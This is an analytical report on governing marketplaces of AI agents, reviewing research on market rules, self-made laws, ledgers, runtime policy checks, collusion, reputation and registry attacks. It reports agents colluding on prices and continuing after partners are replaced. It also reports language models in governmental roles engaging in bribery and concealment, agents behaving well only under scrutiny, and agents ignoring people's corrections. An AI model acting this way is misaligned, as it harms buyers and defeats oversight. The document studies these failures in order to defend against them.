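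A study without a governance system of this kind gives cleaner evidence that rules matter. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) changed only the trading rules in a small market of four buyers and four sellers, all run by language models. The agents' private values and costs stayed the same, and perfect trading would have created $120 of value per period. When the market collected sealed bids and matched the highest with the lowest asking prices, the agents achieved 88.6% of that value. When it paired buyers and sellers at random and let each make one proposal, they achieved 56.4%.

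The best rules also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible value with sealed bids but 35% in an auction where agents arrived one at a time and could accept or post offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81% in that auction but 33% in random pairs. Members of a marketplace would choose their own models, so testing its rules with a single model could be misleading.

### Laws that agents write themselves

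*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studies agents that make their own rules, whereas researchers wrote the rules in the experiments above. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that catches less has to use its savings, and starves if they run out. After each harvest, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity.

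When the lake's capacity is 100, the agents can take 50 units a round indefinitely, and they need only 35. In a harsher version that Rehm calls "fatal", the capacity falls to 56, so the lake can sustain a catch of 28, enough for four agents but not five. Unless the group has saved enough beforehand, it has to expel somebody or let somebody starve. In an intermediate version, early abundance is just enough to make up for later shortages.

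In the self-governing runs, agents can propose laws as short Python programs. A law might limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. The system first runs each proposal on a copy of the game and returns any errors to the agent that proposed it. If the program works, the agents see a summary and a preview of its effects, then vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round.

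Eight models each played every version five times with these powers and five times without them, so each percentage below comes from 40 runs. A run succeeded if the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group expelled a member.

| | Without self-government | With self-government |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate scarcity | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0% | 2.5% |

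Self-government raised survival by 22.5 percentage points under abundance, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. Under fatal scarcity, self-government saved one of 40 groups.

The agents could write the laws they needed, but they usually voted them down. Across the three versions, 16.9% of proposals would have removed an agent whom the preview named, and only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35.4% of proposals to limit catches. Letting a single "dictator" enact laws without a vote raised survival under fatal scarcity to 15%. Letting the models reason at greater length raised it to 27.5%, as did giving the community a treasury of 100 units at the start. With longer reasoning, every successful group expelled an agent, while with the treasury, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

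Rehm then varied how one law that removed an agent appeared on the ballot. When the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, 8.3% of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only in a later crisis, so the preview showed nobody leaving, support rose to 54.7%. Two-thirds of these voters' written explanations mentioned the removal, so most had understood the law. Adding a line that named the agent to be removed reduced support to 32.6%.

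An approval screen is therefore part of the infrastructure and needs testing too. Suppose members of the lamp marketplace vote, through their agents, on a rule to expel sellers that repeatedly misdescribe products. The result might depend on whether the summary on the approval screen says that one current member would have to leave at once. Before relying on such votes, the operator could present the same rule in several ways and check whether the result changes.

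The study also shows that a system can check and run agents' laws as code without translating them from ordinary language. But the fishery allowed only a limited set of actions, and agents could not ignore a law they had voted against.

### When the agents' reasoning fails

The agents that members use in a marketplace may not work properly, and Marsden and colleagues tested what happens to an institution's guarantees when they don't. Their prototype is a simulated mining settlement where agents draw water, dig ore and haul it. A central ledger checks each attempted action against the actual state of the settlement and accepts or refuses it. This is regimentation, because invalid actions never take effect.

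The researchers fixed five guarantees in advance:

- There is only one accepted history of events.
- The ledger refuses every invalid action and gives a reason.
- An agent's duties can be recovered from the ledger alone.
- The ledger never accepts the same work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

They then interfered with the agents in four ways. The original agents were conventional programs with stored beliefs, not language models.

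| Intervention | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|
| Remove the filter that decides which observations become lasting beliefs | Stored beliefs rose from about 800 to 44,000, and accepted actions fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per simulated week |
| Stop the agents in the middle of a task and restart them | They recovered their duties from the ledger and completed a valid action 20 simulated minutes after being stopped |
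| Replace them all with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Accepted actions rose from 16–18 to 321–429 in a quiet week |
| Tell them about a load of ore that did not exist | Agents that trusted the source made about 900 futile attempts per run to act on it |

All five guarantees held in every run. The ledger refused all 5,455 attempts to act on the false report about the ore. When the language model tried to get something that another agent had reserved, it gave up after one to three refusals, an improvement on the original agents, which tried about 40 times.

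Marsden and colleagues argue that designing software to refuse invalid actions doesn't show that it will, just as engineers still have to test whether a database designed to stay consistent does so under load. They therefore separate the guarantees that came under real pressure from one that did not. The check against false claims of having completed a duty was not tested on any false claims, because all 2,581 completion claims the language model made were true.

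The interventions also made agents confused, forgetful or misinformed, but never gave them a reason to defeat the ledger. An agent that repeats an invalid request 900 times is much easier to stop than one that looks for a request the ledger will wrongly accept. Marsden and colleagues leave testing the second kind of agent for future work.

Protecting the record does not keep agents from wasting effort either. The false report never entered the accepted history, but the trusting agents spent the rest of the week acting on it. Only agents told to distrust the source avoided this wasted effort. In the lamp market, a platform could block every attempt to buy nonexistent lamps, but the hotel chain would still have no lamps.

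An institution can also enforce its rules perfectly and still reach bad judgements. In another part of the study, the researchers kept the agents the same but changed how a tribunal in the settlement handled evidence of sabotage. The tribunal blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 cases without a rule that tracked which earlier reading a warning had replaced, and in four cases with the rule. When the researchers degraded this information in stages, false accusations eventually rose about tenfold, but the tribunal kept reaching verdicts at the same rate, and results on one routine check of the grounds for its verdicts improved. An operator who monitored only the number of decisions would have missed the problem. A collusion detector like the Oracle could fail in the same way, and its errors would lead to fines.

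### A constitution still waiting for its test

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) presents a system designed for a large economy of agents that belong to different principals, a setting the other four projects leave out. The system divides power among agents, software and people. Agents vote on rules and on how to split up projects, and the system turns their decisions into smart contracts on a public blockchain. Ordinary software carries out the work within those contracts. People judge disputes, and penalties fall on the principal of the agent responsible.

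The specification defines how agents rank proposals, how reputation rises and falls, and how a panel of people can freeze an agent. It also sets out in advance what would count as failure. For example, it predicts that agents under the full system will complete at least 8 of 10 project milestones, and a result below half would refute that prediction. The main experiment would use 200 agents and 40 runs, and another would vary the population from 50 to 1,000 agents.

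Ruan and Zhang published the AgentCity design in April 2026, describing its experiments as in progress and reporting no results from them. They had run only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. In September, Rehm still listed AgentCity as a design without a completed evaluation. Its central claim, that making each principal accountable will keep the whole economy in line with human intentions, is therefore a hypothesis, as Ruan and Zhang say.

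The planned experiments would also leave out some of the hardest parts. A program with fixed decision rules would stand in for the human judges, and it would be more consistent than real people. The design also assumes that the official agents can be trusted to register members, run debates and turn approved proposals into contracts, so the experiments would not show what happens if one is compromised.

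Still, a written specification can expose problems before anyone runs the system. Ruan and Zhang estimate that AgentCity's treasury would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700. They expect people to adjust the fees and payments to close the gap.

### How the five projects compare

| Project | Agents tested | How the rules work | Main result | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
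| Cournot market | Language models running two firms | Published fines and suspensions | Severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6% of runs | Whether fines or advice caused the change, and how much buyers gained |
| SWARM | Mostly scripted programs | Taxes, audits, fading reputations and freezes | Welfare 40% lower, with no change in toxicity | The effect of the rules as a whole, because agents and payoffs also changed |
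| Self-governing fishery | Eight language models, in groups of five | Agents' own laws, run as code | Survival up 22.5 points under abundance and 2.5 under fatal scarcity | Whether larger groups or other voting rules would do better |
| Mining settlement | Conventional programs, then one language model | A ledger that refuses invalid actions | Five guarantees held when agents failed | Whether they hold against an agent that tries to defeat them |
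| AgentCity | Five agents in a pilot | Smart contracts written by agents, with human judges | None yet | All of its main predictions |

The four completed projects also did not have to solve the problem of identifying agents, because the researchers created every agent and always knew which was which. A firm suspended from the Cournot market could not return under another name, and an agent expelled from the fishery stayed out. In the lamp market, the same penalties would work only alongside agent IDs and a registry, which none of these experiments tested.

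## Are systems of interacting agents too complex to govern?

The prototypes were small: two firms in the Cournot market and five agents in each fishery. A critic could accept all of their results and still doubt that anyone can govern a market with thousands of agents. In its strongest form, this objection makes three separate claims:

- Possible interactions multiply so fast that nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them.
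- Agents can cause harm together while each one obeys every rule that applies to it.
- Agents act within seconds, while managers, regulators and courts need hours, months or years to respond.

All three are broadly correct. How much they matter depends on whether governing a system requires predicting what it will do.

### More combinations than anyone can test

Among *n* agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more.

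| Agents | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

If the operator of a marketplace with 1,000 agents tested one group at a time for a minute each, testing every pair would take almost a year and testing every group of three would take 316 years. Even then, one test per group would not be enough. Reid and colleagues point out that the same starting state can lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat each run, and that agents adapt to one another after deployment.

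Actual testing falls far short of this. According to *FLARE* (2026), developers of multi-agent software tend to write only one or two test cases for the main function. The paper proposes coverage-guided fuzzing, in which a program generates many varied inputs and favours those that trigger behaviour not yet tested. This makes better use of testing time but cannot cover every possible case.

However, a marketplace can apply a rule to every group without testing every group. If all orders pass through the operator, 1,000 agents need only 1,000 connections to it. The operator can check each order as it arrives, so the work grows with the number of messages rather than the number of possible groups. For example, it can block a seller's second sale of the same lamps without predicting which of the 499,500 pairs of agents might attempt one. The older electronic institutions worked this way.

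This works only for rules that someone can state precisely and for interactions that pass through the checkpoint, so it would miss price-fixing by email.

### Checking each action against what came before

Some harms depend on a sequence of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential database and to send emails, but if it reads the database and then sends an email, it may leak the data. Ordinary access controls miss this because they check each action separately.

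Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose checking each action against the whole sequence that led to it. Before an agent acts, a program called a policy engine applies a set of rules, each of which can use four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the step it proposes to take next, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The result is the probability that the proposed step breaks the rule. The engine then calculates the probability that the step breaks at least one rule:

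v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Suppose the hotel chain's purchasing agent has read a confidential budget, which the chain rates 4 out of 5 for sensitivity, and now proposes to email a lamp supplier. A rule against leaks returns 4/5, or 0.8. Another rule limits the agent to 100 steps and returns 0.1 because it has taken 10. The combined score is 1 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82. Depending on the thresholds the chain has set, the engine allows the email, pauses the agent for a person to decide, or blocks the email and ends the task. If the agent had read only the public catalogue, the combined score would be 0.1.

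The engine has to consider only the path the agent took, not every path it might have taken. For most rules it doesn't have to reread that path, because it needs only a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether a person has given approval. The shared record also lets it enforce rules that involve several agents. For example, a bank can stop its trading agent from obtaining, through its advisory agent, information that the law bars the two sides from sharing.

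The reference implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work. It rejects agents that lack documentation or whose definition has changed since registration, then checks each step before the agent takes it. It works with agents built with several common tools, including LangChain and Microsoft Copilot Studio, and covers all the agents in one organisation.

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments and have yet to measure how much delay the checks add. They also list several things the approach cannot yet do:

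- Its scores are not true probabilities. A score of 0.8 signals a serious concern, but nobody has enough labelled records of real runs to show that 80% of such steps are violations.
- An agent that can write and run its own code may act where the engine cannot see it.
- The shared record updates with a slight delay, so the engine may miss a violation when many agents act at once.
- Mild warnings accumulate. If 30 rules each return 0.05, the combined score is 0.79, and the engine may block a step that no single rule would have blocked.
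- When one agent delegates to another, it is unclear how much of the second agent's history should count against the first.

They also assume that agents do not plan ways around the rules. Because the framework covers a single organisation, it would suit the hotel chain's own agents better than the marketplace, where each firm would have to decide how much of its agents' history to share.

A related tool, Agent-C, enforces rules about the order of actions while the model is generating its next step. In experiments reported in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), agents built on freely downloadable models followed the rules 38% of the time on average without safeguards, and agents built on leading closed models 81% of the time. With Agent-C, both groups reached 100%. That is a strong result for enforcing a stated rule, though somebody still has to choose rules that prevent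 the harm.

### Harm without a broken rule

The concern that sound components can form a flawed system predates AI agents. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, showed that algorithms that are fair in isolation may not form a fair system, and that apparently unfair ones can sometimes combine into a fair one. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, who work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, gave a counterexample from lending in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (September 2026).

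Suppose, for example, that ten people apply for loans. Five have long credit histories and five have little history ("thin files"), but the two groups are equally creditworthy. A lending agent's estimates are less certain for people with thin files, so it subtracts 25 points from their scores and only 5 from the others'. It then approves anyone whose adjusted score is at least 60.

| True score | Adjusted score, long history | Decision | Adjusted score, thin file | Decision |
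|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | Refuse | 25 | Refuse |
| 60 | 55 | Refuse | 35 | Refuse |
| 70 | 65 | Approve | 45 | Refuse |
| 80 | 75 | Approve | 55 | Refuse |
| 90 | 85 | Approve | 65 | Approve |

The local check tests whether applicants with the same adjusted score receive the same decision. The agent passes because it approves both applicants who score 65 and refuses both who score 55. But it approves 60% of people with long credit histories and only 20% of equally creditworthy people with thin files. If the bank has a collective rule that this gap must stay below 5 percentage points, the agents can break it while passing every local check.

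In general, an agent in the proof calculates

adjusted score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty + random error

where λ measures how strongly the agent penalises uncertainty. Whenever λ is positive and one group's uncertainty is greater, that group's scores shift downwards, and a threshold between the two distributions produces unequal approval rates.

One counterexample proves that local compliance does not guarantee collective compliance, but it does not show that this failure is common or that interaction causes it. In the table, a single agent produces the whole gap, and an auditor who compared that agent's approval rates would notice it. The problem is what the local check measures. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that their example is mainly about unequal measurement quality.

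Their simulation adds a link between 200 lending agents, which all respond to the same signal about the bank's losses by penalising uncertainty more heavily. Over 400 steps, the gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points with no local violations. The gap stayed at 5.2 points when a monitor tracked it, restricted some agents once it passed 5 points, and sent corrections to the rest.

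This supports monitoring aggregate outcomes, but the conditions were favourable. The agents were simple formulas, not language models, and the monitor had immediate access to the exact gap. A real bank might not know which group each applicant belongs to, and might not learn about its losses for months. The simulation also left out what the restrictions would cost the business.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that when a forbidden capability requires two others at once, it is possible for two agents to reach it together even though neither can alone. Suppose one of the hotel chain's agents can read suppliers' sealed bids but cannot contact anyone outside the firm, while another can message suppliers but cannot read the bids. Neither agent alone can reveal one supplier's price to another supplier, but together they can. Of 900 recorded sequences of tool use, 42.6% involved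 capabilities that had to be combined in this way.

Spera also shows how to check for this without testing all 10³⁰¹ groups. An auditor lists everything the 1,000 agents can do, adds each new capability that some combination makes possible, and repeats until the list stops growing. Adding an agent never removes a capability, so if the forbidden capability is not on the final list, no smaller group can reach it either.

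However, the auditor must know every dangerous combination in advance. In a large market, the full population will often be able to reach something forbidden, and working out which small groups are responsible is computationally much harder. Spera's company has a provisional patent on the method.

### Acting before people can respond

Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a person can intervene. The ways to reverse a deal between firms, such as a dispute process or a court case, also work at human speed.

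People can also fail to correct agents when they have plenty of time. Reid and colleagues describe four agents that were organising an event together in mid-2025. One invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. The agents treated the file as proof that the list existed and searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

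One response to the speed problem is to automate the first reaction and leave later decisions to people. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) does this by adding a deadline to the usual approval step. In its purchasing-agent example, a program suspends any order of €50,000 or more and gives a manager 600 seconds to approve, refuse or change it. If the manager changes the order, the program checks it again. If the manager does not answer in time, the program refuses the order.

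The deadline should be no longer than the period in which someone can still undo the action cheaply. Whether people can meet it is a question of staffing, which Besanson analyses with queueing theory. Suppose one manager takes two minutes on average to review an order and so can handle 30 an hour. With requests arriving at random, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ)

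where λ is now the number of requests per hour and μ is the number the manager can handle. At 20 requests an hour, the average wait is 4 minutes. At 28 an hour, it is 28 minutes, nearly three times the deadline, and many orders would lapse. A 40% increase in requests makes the wait seven times longer. The firm would then have to hire more managers, send them fewer orders or accept more automatic refusals.

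Refusing by default makes sense for desk lamps, which can usually wait a day, but less sense for an urgent repair. It also limits how quickly the firm can make large purchases through its agents, however fast the agents are.

Besanson tested the design in 50 simulated runs and found no violations of its absolute rules, as one would expect when a program can check a rule exactly and always does so. When Besanson introduced errors into the checks, violations increased with the errors.

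Reid and colleagues suggest a similar division of work. They also recommend inserting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them, and reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills.

In the lamp market, automation can keep the $60,000 in escrow from the first few seconds of a dispute, while the operator takes a week to decide who is at fault. If the hotel chain has already paid an unknown seller on the open internet, there may be no one who can hold the money, and detecting the problem faster will not recover it.

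### What the checks cost

Checking every action would be impractical if each check took long. The available measurements suggest that how long a check takes depends mainly on whether it uses fixed rules or a language model. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* presents open-source software from Microsoft that checks agents' actions and includes circuit breakers and a way to shut agents down. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* measures the delay this software adds.

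Three research projects have tested other designs. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) verifies agents' tools cryptographically and records their use in a ledger. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the operating system, and *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses a language model to judge critical operations.

| System | Type of check | Added time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit (vendor's own figures) | Fixed rules, trust scores and an audit log | 0.07 milliseconds per action at the median; 0.42 at the 99th percentile |
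| *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* | Cryptographic checks and a ledger | 10 milliseconds in a 60-second run by five agents |
| *ActPlane* | 32 fixed rules | 1.9% more time on recorded agent actions |
| *AgentBouncer* | About 8 language-model judgements per task | 79% more time, 38% higher cost |
| AgentSentinel, a rival design that *AgentBouncer* also tested | About 64 language-model calls per task | 356% more time, 364% higher cost |

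Microsoft advertises a delay below 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of actions, but its benchmark supports this only for the rule check. Adding trust scoring and the audit log raises the figure to 0.42 milliseconds. That is still far shorter than a call to a language model, which Microsoft says takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds. The *ActPlane* figure comes from runs in which no rule was triggered, so it excludes the overhead of handling a violation.

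The delay from fixed checks also seems to grow slowly as agents are added. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 raised the total delay from 6.9 to 30 milliseconds, roughly in proportion to the number of agents and much more slowly than the number of possible groups. These figures are for checks inside one system, though. If the hotel chain's software had to check the supplier's registry before each order, it would also have to wait for the network and the supplier's computers.

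*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found the same divide among safeguards for agents that control robots. Purely rule-based checks took almost no time per task, a single call to a small specialised model took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and designs that used language models to reason took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds. Besanson advises against using a second language model to approve actions, because it adds delay and can be as unpredictable as the agent it checks.

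But fixed rules take little computation partly because they are used for simple checks. A program can compare an order with a spending limit almost instantly. Judging whether "standard plug" will mislead a foreign buyer requires understanding language, so a marketplace may have to pay for slower checks on some messages or leave them unchecked.

Governance can also affect how well agents do their work, as the welfare losses in SWARM suggested. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) added a governance procedure of about 5,200 characters to agents' instructions for healthcare administration. The procedure did not reliably help weaker models, while a single sentence telling one of them to verify its changes raised its successes from 2 to 4 out of 20 tasks. The full procedure raised Claude Opus 4.8's success on one type of task from 24% to 40%, but some other leading models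 gained almost nothing. The samples were small, and the procedure was text for the model to read, not an external check. Still, the results suggest that long instructions can take up capacity an agent needs for its task.

### Harms that no statistic captures

Monitoring outcomes works only if somebody can define the harm as a number. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues accept that some principles are hard to define this way, including respect for dignity and non-manipulation in a rich sense. Suppose the lamp suppliers' agents learn to pressure hesitant buyers by inventing deadlines. Sales, prices and refunds might all look normal, and the buyers might never find out that the deadlines were false.

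One partial remedy is to look for unusual behaviour instead of a specific harm. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a score that compares the mix of decisions agents make with the mix the bank expects. It is 1 when the two match exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. In a simulation where agents first shifted among harmless actions and only later turned to a prohibited one, the score provided a median of 65 steps' warning before the violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted prohibited actions. The researchers built that early shift into the simulation. If agents caused harm while keeping the usual mix of decisions, or if the expected mix already included the harm, the score would not fall.

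Complexity can also make it impossible to say who is responsible. When a bad outcome results from many reasonable actions, even a complete log does not identify a culprit. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite work showing that checking a decision process in advance for such gaps in responsibility is, in general, computationally intractable. They recommend deciding beforehand which person will answer for each part of the system. This ensures that somebody has to respond, but it does not reveal what caused the harm.

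For these reasons, some firms will decide that they cannot govern a particular system well enough to deploy it. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors cannot approve behaviour they are unable to list or guarantee. The usual solution is to restrict what the agents may do until an ordinary risk assessment can cover it. For instance, the hotel chain could let its agent buy only from a fixed catalogue at listed prices. The agent would be much easier to govern but could no longer negotiate.

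## Would the infrastructure be too fragile?

Rules that work when everyone follows them may fail once someone has a reason to defeat them. The hotel chain could lose money because a seller uses deception to get past the marketplace's checks, because the people or programs that run the marketplace abuse their power, because a central component breaks or someone takes control of it, or because the seller never joined the marketplace. A safeguard against one of these failures may not prevent the others.

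Fragility matters most when people come to depend on the infrastructure. Suppose the hotel chain used to phone a new supplier's earlier customers, but stops because the supplier appears in a register. If the entry is false, the chain is worse off than it would be with no register.

### When participants deceive the system

Governments have long fought cartels among human firms. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) groups the remedies into penalties, rewards for confessing, monitoring, market design, and rules for the overseers, and covers how each might apply to AI agents. The European Commission rewarded a confession in 2016, when it fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion but spared MAN a fine of about €1.2 billion for revealing the cartel. A marketplace could likewise spare the first supplier to report a price agreement,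 which would give each supplier a reason to confess before the others.

The study is conceptual and has no experiments of its own. It cites a simulation in which a penalty for pricing above the market average pushed collusion close to zero. But those agents were simple learning programs, and the penalty was part of the formula they learned from. A marketplace could not impose the penalty that way, because it can fine its members but cannot change the formula their agents learn from.

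Collusion between AI agents is harder to attribute than collusion in a human cartel, where investigators can look for the meeting at which managers fixed the price. Two sales agents may charge the same price because they have learned not to undercut each other, or because they run on the same model and read the same market data. Even if the operator is sure they colluded, it may be unclear whether the supplier, the agent's developer or the model's developer should be held responsible. Offering leniency in exchange for reporting collusion doesn't help much either if the agents never made an agreement that one of them could recognise.

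Useful cooperation can also look like collusion. If the two suppliers' agents privately arrange to share a lorry, delivery gets cheaper, but a monitor that flags private coordination would penalise them. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) includes such cases in its tests of monitors that read both the agents' messages and their models' internal activity. Its honest groups include agents that coordinate legitimately in a private channel and agents that are told to collude but refuse. A marketplace would have to make the same distinctions with less information, because it normally cannot observe the internal activity of its members' models.

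Agents may adapt to whatever the operator measures. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits in addition to audits triggered by warning signs, so that agents cannot behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Reading an agent's written reasoning is not enough. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. The survey adds that most evidence on collusion comes from simulated markets.

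Excluding an offender may not end the collusion. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had learned to collude for a reward continued after the reward stopped. When the researchers replaced one partner, the remaining agent still behaved collusively. If the reward was still available, collusion formed again around that agent, even with newcomers that ran on other models. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but agents with partial memory often continued to collude. If the marketplace suspends one lamp supplier, it may therefore also have to require the other to wipe its agent's memory.

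### Reputations that agents can discard

Penalties lose much of their force if an agent can return under a new name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that wins business through its reputation but can at any point take its customers' money and start again. In simplified form, cheating pays when

G > (V₁ − V₂) + K + S

Here G is the gain from cheating, V₁ is the future profit the agent can expect under its present identity, and V₂ is the profit it can expect under a new one. K is the cost of re-entering the market, and S is any deposit the agent forfeits.

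Suppose a lamp seller could keep $40,000 in advance payments without delivering anything. Its current identity is worth $50,000 in future profit, a new one is worth $35,000, and re-entry costs $1,000. With no deposit, cheating would cost the seller $16,000, leaving a net gain of $24,000. A deposit of more than $24,000 would remove the incentive, but honest sellers would have to lock up the same amount, and small ones might not be able to afford it. Alternatively, the marketplace could tie each agent to a verified company and ban the company if its agent cheats. The seller would then lose the whole $50,000, which is more than the $40,000 it could keep.

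A good reputation also attracts larger orders, which increase both the profit an agent stands to lose and the amount it can steal. Gatta and colleagues therefore treat reputation as something that can encourage theft as well as deter it.

Current reputation systems are easy to distort. *AgentValve* (2026) reports on registries built to ERC-8004, a proposed standard for listing and rating agents on public blockchains. On each of three blockchains, more than 98% of reviews included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top-scoring review could raise the median rated agent's score above 90. Agent counts are no more reliable. Reid and colleagues note that researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

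### When the overseers break the rules

A marketplace might use AI agents to admit members, investigate complaints and impose penalties. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested how language models behave with that kind of authority by giving them the roles of government institutions, such as a treasury, a parliament or a court.

Each simulation had between 21 and 28 agents in one of three structures. The "communist" structure concentrated power in a central executive. The "socialist" one had an elected parliament and a mixed economy with a planning commission, and the "us_federal" one separated the executive, the legislature and the courts. The researchers caution that these structures do not represent real countries. At each step, agents saw recent events and wrote what they would do next. A program called the Game Master passed on their messages and determined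 the results, but did not introduce any corrupt events itself.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored each segment of the transcripts from 0 to 5 for abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and scale of harm. A run counted as a governance failure if any segment had a weighted score of at least 3 and Gemini's confidence was at least 70 out of 100. Severe corruption required a score of at least 3.5 in one of eight core categories, such as bribery or fraud. The table shows the percentage of runs with any governance failure, followed by the percentage with severe corruption.

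| Model | Central executive | Elected parliament, mixed economy | Separated branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.5 / 50 | 30 / 10 | 75 / 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 10 | 10 / 0 | 80 / 40 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100 / 60 | 70 / 30 | 90 / 50 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 / 70 | 100 / 80 | 90 / 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 / 80 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 100 |

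Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost everywhere. The evidence is weak because each failure rate comes from only 8 to 12 runs. GPT-5 Mini failed in 30% of runs in one structure and 75% in another, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (7% to 65% and 43% to 95%).

It is also unclear why one structure was safer. The researchers credit distributed authority and collective oversight, but Claude's worst results came from the structure with separated branches, which had courts, a legislature and an audit office. The structures also differed in their economy and in the number and roles of their agents. Nor does capability explain why some models failed everywhere, as the researchers suggest. The Qwen models are small, and the 9B version had less severe corruption than the 4B version in two of the three structures.

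The judge's errors add further uncertainty. In a sample of 200 segments, people agreed with 82% of its corruption flags, and it caught 74% of the segments that people considered corrupt. The researchers infer that their rates are slightly too low. But a single false flag can cause a whole run to be counted as a failure, so the rates for runs could instead be too high.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru also say that light safeguards reduce corruption in some settings but do not reliably prevent severe cases. However, they did not run the comparisons they had planned to isolate the effects of a written charter, a ban on private messages or a ban on transfers. The study therefore supports testing an automated tribunal in its intended role before giving it power, but it does not support any particular safeguard.

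Human overseers can also be corrupt, or gradually adopt the views of the firms they supervise. Idowu and colleagues recommend that operators rotate overseers and that they not let the team that tunes an agent for performance control the thresholds for detecting collusion. An auditor also needs to check the quality of decisions, because the tribunal in the mining settlement worked at its usual pace while making many more false accusations.

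### One registry or several?

Suppose the hotel chain checks every seller against a registry before it buys. A single organisation could register all the sellers, or three could each register a third of them.

| Event | One registry | Three registries |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The chain cannot check any seller, so it has to stop buying or buy unchecked | The chain cannot check a third of sellers |
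| Stolen signing key | A thief can make a false seller look genuine to every buyer, and every member needs new credentials | A thief can fool every buyer that accepts that registry, but only its members need new credentials |
| Biased operator | The operator can delay or remove a rival's agents, which have nowhere else to register | The rival can move, but dishonest sellers can also look for the most lenient registry |

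Having three registries limits the damage from an outage more than the damage from a stolen key. If buyers accept all three, a thief needs to break into only the weakest, much as the DigiNotar intruder could issue certificates for Google's sites. Buyers can reduce this risk by accepting each registry's signature only for its own members.

Separate registries also have to coordinate. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) says that a federation lets participants ban one organisation's registry without everyone's agreement. But *AgentHub* (2025) lists two open questions about revocation: who may revoke an agent, and how the revocation should spread between copies of a registry. If one registry removes a seller at noon and another updates its copy at midnight, buyers who check the second will still see the seller listed for those twelve hours.

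An honest seller that moves to another registry may lose its history. According to *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), some systems build an agent's network address into its identity, so old logs become ambiguous when the address changes. A dominant operator may benefit from such obstacles. Chan and colleagues warn that such an operator could shut out competitors by refusing to recognise their IDs, and that a widely used but insecure system would be hard to replace.

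Keeping several copies of one registry is a different kind of protection. A common design with five copies keeps working if two of them crash, but it assumes that no copy deliberately breaks the rules. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what happens when that assumption fails in SAGA, a system in which a central Provider registers agents and checks whether one agent may contact another. Someone who controlled parts of the Provider could admit agents with no verified owner, expose private data, block revocations or permit forbidden contacts.

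Laws and colleagues built and measured several defences. The strongest requires a large group of copies to agree on every operation, and it handled about 1% as many common requests as the original system. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95% of the original capacity, and having agents' owners send test requests kept about 85%. These two methods detect most kinds of misconduct rather than prevent them. A mixed design reserves the strongest defence for the most powerful agents.

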